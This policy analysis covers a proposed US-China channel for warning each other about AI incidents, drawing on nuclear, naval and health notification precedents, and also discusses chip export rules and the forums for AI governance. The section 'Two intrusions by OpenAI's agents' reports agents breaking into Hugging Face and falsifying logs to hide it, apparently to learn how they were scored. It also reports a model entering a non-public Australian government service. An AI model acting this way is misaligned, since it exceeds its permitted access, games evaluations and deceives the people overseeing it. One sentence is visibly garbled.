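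On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what the two sides must report, or what either should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, but accounts such as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cover military decisions, not the channel. The dialogue round that UDN reported for 27 November was an obvious chance to settle these details, but neither government has since announced a threshold or said that anyone has used the channel.

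Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA reports him as saying that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

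### What earlier agreements required

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet government admitted on television that there had been an accident. By then people in several countries had spent days outdoors under the radioactive cloud.

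Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, embarrassment over it had helped produce a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention is one of four agreements that governments could learn from when setting up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

| Agreement | What triggers a warning | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971** | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Few publicly known uses |
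| **US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972** | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies; planned activities that endanger ships or aircraft | Usually three to five days ahead for planned activities; none fixed for incidents | Dangerous encounters became much rarer, though Soviet ships bumped two American ones in 1988 |
| **Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986** | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety | "Forthwith" | Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011; no country admitted to the cloud of ruthenium over Europe in 2017 |
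| **International Health Regulations, 2005 version** | A few named diseases, or any event that meets two of four tests | 24 hours after assessing the event | China reported COVID-19 slowly; South Africa reported Omicron quickly |

A list of triggers is easy to apply but misses events its drafters didn't foresee. In November 1979, American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape. The American military soon saw the mistake, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter within a week to express his alarm. The 1971 agreement covered unidentified objects and interference with warning systems, but not an error like this one.

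The health regulations handle unforeseen events better because their reporting criteria also work for a disease that nobody has seen before. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread across borders, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. They must report the event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

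Good tests don't help if the people who apply them never hear the bad news. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia, and on 3 January the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. World Health Organization staff learned of the outbreak from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and from a disease-monitoring service, and asked China about it on 1 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, though the regulations require a first answer within one day. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had held back the virus's genome for more than a week before other Chinese scientists published it on 11 January. If engineers at an AI company fear their managers, news of an incident could be held back in the same way, however good the international agreement is.

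The naval agreement worked best of the four, partly because both sides used it even when there was no crisis. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the previous year's incidents, and naval attachés passed on complaints, so most disputes never reached ministers. China and the United States have a similar arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their navies reviewed a year of encounters in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

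The precedents from hacking are less encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a line for cyber incidents to their existing crisis links. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election and received a noncommittal reply. Obama and Xi also provided for a hotline in their 2015 agreement on hacking, but there is little public record of it.

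### Choosing the trigger

Experts disagree about how serious an AI incident should be before one government calls the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

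Triolo's trigger would catch the first signs of trouble, but agents may soon enter systems without permission many times a day. If the channel carried 50 such reports a day, officials could overlook the one about a power grid. Chan's trigger avoids this problem, but officials may not know for weeks how much harm an intrusion has done. A government can also mistake a harmless intrusion for preparation for war, and the power grid agent at the start of this section might do no damage.

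Four questions modelled on those in the health regulations would fit the purpose better. Did the system enter or damage computers in the other country? Could the victim plausibly blame a government? Could the system still be active there, or return? Did it reach something vital, such as a hospital, a power grid or a military network? Officials would send a warning at once if any two answers were yes, and put lesser cases in a monthly list. The second question is about p, so it follows directly from the reason to have a channel.

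Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have experience with warning each other about deliberate attacks. In December 2017, Vladimir Putin thanked Trump for CIA information that had helped to stop an attack in St Petersburg. Relations between the two governments had become far worse by March 2024, when Washington warned Moscow that extremists planned to attack large gatherings. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

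### Who sends the warning, and how fast

Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side about an incident. The United States still has no such federal rule.

A company could instead contact the foreign victim directly, which would be faster. But an American company that called a Chinese ministry might worry about sanctions and lawsuits, and the ministry might wonder whether the company spoke for Washington. The company could avoid some of the delay by sending the same short message to its own government and a technical office that both governments recognise. Its government would then have a few hours to confirm or correct the message.

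Triolo would have dedicated technical staff handle incident warnings, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent's Treasury has led the negotiations, but it has no obvious qualification to interpret a runaway agent's logs. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Combined, these proposals would have technical staff handle most cases, with a rule for when they must alert leaders.

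The military could also be responsible for nuclear and similar cases. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Global Times reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. If an agent enters a military network, the official who learns of it shouldn't have to spend the first hour deciding which line to use. The simplest solution is to send the same message on both lines.

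The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and his colleagues work, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Cold War experience supports this, as operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour so that both sides knew the equipment worked and somebody was awake. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a global communications system resilient enough to help prevent or contain a conflict. A backup system like this matters more for AI incidents than for most accidents, because a runaway agent could disrupt the networks that would normally carry a warning.

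The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good model for what to send. Under it, a country first reports what happened, when and where. As it learns more, it adds the assumed cause, the likely course of events and the protective measures it has taken or planned. After an AI incident, a government could first name the affected systems, give the times of the activity and say whether the developer has stopped it, then report the cause in a later message.

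Deadlines add up when a warning has to pass through several offices. Suppose a company takes the 72 hours that New York's law will allow, its government then takes the 48 hours that the health regulations give countries to assess an event, and officials take the 24 hours allowed for notification. The warning could arrive six days after the company discovered the incident, even though everyone met their deadlines. A government that thinks its grid is under attack will probably act much sooner. For serious cases, the company and its government would have to work at the same time and send a message within hours, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

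### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, during an OpenAI safety exercise, agents built with the company's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated independently and, in findings published in August, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scoring them.

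The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its later technical report. Even a perfect channel between governments could not have carried an explanation until nine days after the attack began. If the platform had been Chinese, its owners would have faced hundreds of coordinated intruders that covered their tracks, which looks much more like the work of an intelligence service than a test gone wrong.

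In the second case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients.

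Some of that delay came after OpenAI found the intrusion. It waited at least ten days to report it, and perhaps as many as 40, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring a warning within 24 hours of discovery would have removed most of that wait, but OpenAI wouldn't have found the intrusion any sooner.

The proposed triggers give different answers if the victims had been Chinese.

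| Trigger | A Chinese Hugging Face | A Chinese health statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised access by an agent** | Warn | Warn |
| **Serious physical or economic harm** | Unclear until someone counts the cost | No warning |
| **Any two of the four questions** | Warn: the agents got in, hid their tracks and might have returned | Warn: the model got in, and the victim was a government |

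Australia is an American ally, so its officials had little reason to think that the United States had attacked them. Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect an attack, and would be less likely to believe that OpenAI had taken two months to notice. The channel could increase their suspicion. Suppose China detects an intrusion and thinks accident and attack equally likely. If it believes that the United States reports 80% of accidents and never announces an attack, the chance that the intrusion was an accident falls to about 17% when no call comes. If a developer doesn't know what its agents have done, its government can't report the accident, and the rival has more reason to suspect an attack.

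The two governments could reduce this danger by letting the victim ask first. Under the health regulations, the World Health Organization can ask a country about an outbreak it hasn't reported. Similarly, China could describe an intrusion to Washington, which would ask American companies whether they recognised it. If OpenAI had received such a question about the Australian portal in June, it would have known where to look.

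### What the receiver owes

A government's first duty on receiving a warning is to get it to the people monitoring for threats, because otherwise the warning may do no good. In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time.

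A government that receives a warning should also avoid punishing the government that sent it. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for its advanced science. Other countries learned that reporting a new variant could do them serious harm. American and Chinese officials could promise not to use a warning as grounds for new sanctions or publish it without consent. Both promises would be hard to keep if an American AI agent had just shut down a hospital in Shanghai.

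For a warning to work, the government receiving it must at least answer. In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said nothing until the United States made it public, then claimed it was a weather balloon blown off course. American officials believed it was for spying, though some later thought wind might have pushed it off its planned route. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

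Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that an earlier hotline to China had also failed, ringing for hours in an empty room. Some Chinese strategists think American forces will take more risks near China's coast if they know they can call on a crisis hotline afterwards. Beijing also tends to suspend military contacts to show anger, which cuts off communication when both sides need it most.

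An AI channel might avoid some of this, since a warning about a company's runaway agent doesn't excuse a military patrol. It would be more likely to work if technicians could acknowledge a message without asking a minister, and if both governments agreed in advance that acknowledging one would not count as a concession. They could practise with routine messages while relations are good, but it is harder to test whether China would answer during the next dispute over Taiwan or chips.

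## How the wider US–China rivalry affects cooperation on AI

Disputes over Taiwan can disrupt working contacts between the United States and China. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, which China claims as its own. Within days the Chinese government cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on crime, drugs, illegal migration and climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

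China still had an interest in a stable climate and in avoiding collisions at sea, but it gave up talks on both to punish the United States for something else. If the overall relationship determines what is possible, a crisis could end cooperation in every area of AI governance, so it hardly matters which one looks easiest.

But China kept cooperating in some areas. Three weeks after the 2022 announcement, its regulators agreed to let American inspectors examine the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, which Beijing had resisted for more than a decade. If China had refused, those companies could have been removed from US stock exchanges under an American law. China also made exceptions after suspending the arms control talks. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and in November Xi joined Biden in the statement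 on nuclear weapons and AI.

In these cases, Beijing cut only the contacts it could do without for a while. A new AI channel would probably be easy to cut at first, because China would lose nothing immediately by refusing to answer it.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi authorised official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi seemed serious then about an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a large American delegation arrived in Geneva for the talks the following May with high hopes. Four attendees recalled that the Chinese officials soon turned to export controls. The newspaper doesn't say which side the four were on, but China's summary of the meeting also mentioned Chinese complaints about American restrictions.

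The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led China's delegation, which suggests that the Chinese government saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States. On the day of the talks, Biden announced 100% tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

Sullivan says Beijing sees American proposals for limits as traps, but also that Chinese officials found loss of control too abstract to matter for the way AI was spreading in China. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that the Chinese see several races, including ones in manufacturing and robots, while Americans see one. From that point of view, a chip shortage, which affected the whole economy, was a more immediate problem than a runaway model.

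By 2026 the Mythos model had made the danger more concrete, and Chinese officials were more willing to discuss it even though the export controls remained. This suggests that their willingness depended on the issue as well as on US–China relations. But relations had also improved after the trade truce of October 2025, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

### What the November chip rule restricts

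The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A rule of 16 November 2026 largely closes this gap.

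Under the new rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or several other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

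Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips' combined performance score is 16 million, so the operator now needs a licence, even though the chips were installed before the rule existed. It wouldn't need one to rent out 500. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about two years to do the computation that outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies room for small projects abroad, but makes it much harder for them to train a frontier model there.

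Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement.

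The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington has therefore tightened controls on access to computing power while dropping its attempt to require licenses for exporting models.

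### How Beijing answered

The day after Washington released its rule curbing China's access to AI chips, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for a return to consultation (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Both ministries said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, but China didn't cancel the summit.

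The Nvidia scandal didn't stop the meeting either. American officials said beforehand that Trump would not raise it, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that it had not come up.

In El Financiero's *Xi Jinping apuesta por ser cordial con Trump* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero says China is showing restraint because it blames divisions inside the American government for the latest restrictions, considers Trump its best option, and wants to stop the controls from multiplying. China needed good relations with Trump because his government had just acted against it.

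The Shenzhen meeting is useful evidence that AI talks can survive a serious dispute over chips, but weaker evidence that they would survive other crises. Xi was hosting a regional summit that week and would have embarrassed himself by turning Trump away, and both men wanted to preserve the trade truce. A confrontation over Taiwan would give Xi much stronger reasons to cut contact. The presidents' meeting also doesn't show that officials held the more detailed AI talks planned for 27 November.

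### Who gains by waiting

Chan thinks the American lead makes Trump more comfortable with talks. But it can also make China want to delay a deal. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and if it expects to be stronger later, it can expect better terms then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting agreement to limit AI development is worth 100 a year in total, and each side's share depends on its strength when they sign. China would get 30 a year if it signed now. If it waited two years and caught up somewhat, it would get nothing for two years and then 45 a year. If each year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10%, signing now is worth 300 to China and waiting about 365, so China would wait. It would sign now only if it expected its later share to be less than about 37 a year.

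The United States would get 70 a year now, worth 700, so it would gain by waiting only if it expected a later share above 86. American officials who see a winner-take-all race expect roughly that, so both sides may hold out.

This argument applies much less to a warning about a runaway AI agent. Neither government would get a bigger share of the benefit by waiting until it was stronger, and both would go without warnings while they waited. The American lead should therefore be a bigger obstacle to limits on development than to the incident channel, so the prospects for cooperation still depend on the area even when the rivalry affects all of them.

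### Tying AI to other disputes

Issue linkage means making an agreement on one matter depend on another. It can make a deal possible when each side wants something different. In a hypothetical example, China dislikes one measure and the United States dislikes another, but each country gains overall from adopting both.

| | Value to the US | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| **China enforces rules against copying American models and removing their safeguards** | 4 | −1 |
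| **The US grants more chip licences** | −2 | 5 |
| **Both together** | 2 | 4 |

The November rule would make such a trade fairly easy to arrange, because BIS will decide on licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Washington could approve more licences without changing the rule, and stop approving them if China broke the agreement.

The two governments have made a similar exchange before. China suspended cooperation against drug trafficking in 2022 over Taiwan. It resumed that cooperation in November 2023, and the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist. A government that can win a concession by resuming cooperation has a reason to suspend it again.

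Tying an AI agreement to other disputes is most harmful when both sides already want the agreement. If a warning channel benefits both sides, neither needs concessions elsewhere to accept it, and tying it to other disputes only adds ways for it to fail. If the channel depended on avoiding a breakdown over tariffs, minerals and chips, and each dispute had an independent 80% chance of getting through the year without one, the channel would have about a 51% chance of surviving the year. These disputes often flare up together, so the real odds might be better, but they would still be worse than for a channel that stood alone.

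The AI dialogue is already closely linked to the trade dispute because the same officials lead both. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire on 27 November, the date planned for the AI round. El Financiero describes that deadline as a test of how China would respond to the chip rule. Bessent says the understanding on human control is separate from competition, but both governments would have to keep it separate. Beijing can withhold the AI talks if it treats them as a favour to Washington.

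Offering chips would also weaken Washington's position, because more licences would reduce the lead that, on Chan's account, makes Trump willing to talk. The offer may also become less valuable to China over time. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that export controls have pushed China to invest harder in its own chips and will stop working as intended if it succeeds. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it builds its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

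### Who should govern AI?

Washington, Beijing and the United Nations favour different places for international discussion of AI.

| | Preferred approach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Direct talks with China and partnerships with friendly states; no "globalist" regulation | The dialogue with China has begun; Trump is seeking closer AI cooperation with Australia, India and Japan |
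| **China** | A World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, with the UN as the main channel for global governance | 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 |
| **United Nations** | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states, alongside a scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |

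In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump called AI almost entirely positive but said it needed care, and he promised to block any global attempt to control it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi, however, asked him that same day for closer coordination on AI risks. The two positions are compatible with a bilateral warning channel, but not with a global regulator.

*29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reports that China first proposed the organisation in July 2025, a year before the signing. The agreement commits the organisation to making AI safe, fair and beneficial, which almost any government could accept. Published summaries mention no inspections or limits on models. The organisation could still be useful for training and advice, but it isn't yet a way to restrain the companies that build frontier AI.

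The UN's dialogue has the widest membership and the least power. It produces a summary of the discussion. It excludes military uses of AI, so it can't address the promises Trump and Xi have made about human control of weapons. It attracts smaller countries mainly because they get to speak.

Those countries often want access to AI more than limits on it. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, a complaint that appeals to states affected by American chip controls.

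Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founding members. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members, and four months later both appeared on the American list of countries that need chip licences. BIS cited the risk of diversion, not their membership. Still, a government that can get training from Beijing but needs Washington's permission to buy chips may well see China as the more generous partner.

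Other countries also control information that both the US and China would need. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors checking a cap on AI training would want those figures, but an agreement between the US and China alone couldn't guarantee access to them.

### Should domestic rules come first?

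Ball, who went on to advise the Trump White House on AI, thinks global governance currently has no path to success. He argues that international institutions are weakening and that the United States and China are contesting the standards they would have to share. He also doubts that anyone could enforce worldwide limits without monitoring how every country uses AI, which would conflict with national sovereignty.

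Ball therefore wants the United States to develop working rules at home and offer them to others when an opportunity arises. Under his proposal, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers. A developer that passed its audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. Several bodies would compete, and the government could withdraw a body's licence for negligence. Ball also thinks private organisations can operate across borders more easily than governments.

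Incident warnings support the first part of his argument, because a domestic rule requiring incident reports would make any promise to warn Beijing more useful. A private auditor might also be able to exchange methods with a Chinese laboratory more easily than an American security agency could.

But a private American auditor would need Beijing's permission to examine a Chinese company's unreleased model, and export controls might limit what the auditor could explain in return. Protection from American lawsuits would matter little to a company with few American customers. A private body also can't promise that an army will keep humans in charge of its weapons. Governments have to deal with each other directly on nuclear decisions and military crises.

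Ball accepts that diplomacy can be worthwhile and that brief opportunities for it may arise. Diplomacy and domestic rulemaking don't have to happen in a fixed order. If American and Chinese officials first agreed on which facts an incident warning should contain, each government could write those facts into its domestic reporting rules, which could save them from having to reconcile incompatible rules later.

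### Which arrangements last

Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. Biden's AI dialogue lapsed when Trump replaced him, although neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. A summit pledge can remain formally in place after the officials who were supposed to build on it stop meeting.

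Routine contacts sometimes continue when relations worsen. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, but said it would still notify the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Both countries already had staff and equipment for exchanging the notices, and each would be in danger if the other mistook a test for an attack.

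Either country can end bilateral talks on its own, even when they have become routine. The American and Chinese navies had held safety talks since 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 and they did not resume until April 2024. The international AI standards committee is harder to stop because it has other members. If one country walks out, it loses its vote and the rest continue writing the standards.

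The AI dialogue would therefore be more likely to survive if it produced something that both sides used every month, such as shared test results or notices of software flaws. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after their May summit, offers a model. Its officials first met by video on 13 November, three days before the chip rule, and its working group on agriculture was due to hold its first meeting soon. Experts can meet this way without a summit, although their ministers can still stop them.

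American politics could also disrupt the talks. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which leaves Trump less room to deliver on promises to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). He can set up an incident channel without Congress, but Congress would have to pass any federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents. Offering China chips would also be harder. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, and Congress could write stricter controls into law.

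The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and the trade truce expires a week later. Alison Szalwinski of The Asia Group considers an extension plausible after the presidents meet at the G20 in December, according to Mint's *Trump and Xi's show of friendship is good for markets*. If they don't extend it, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.
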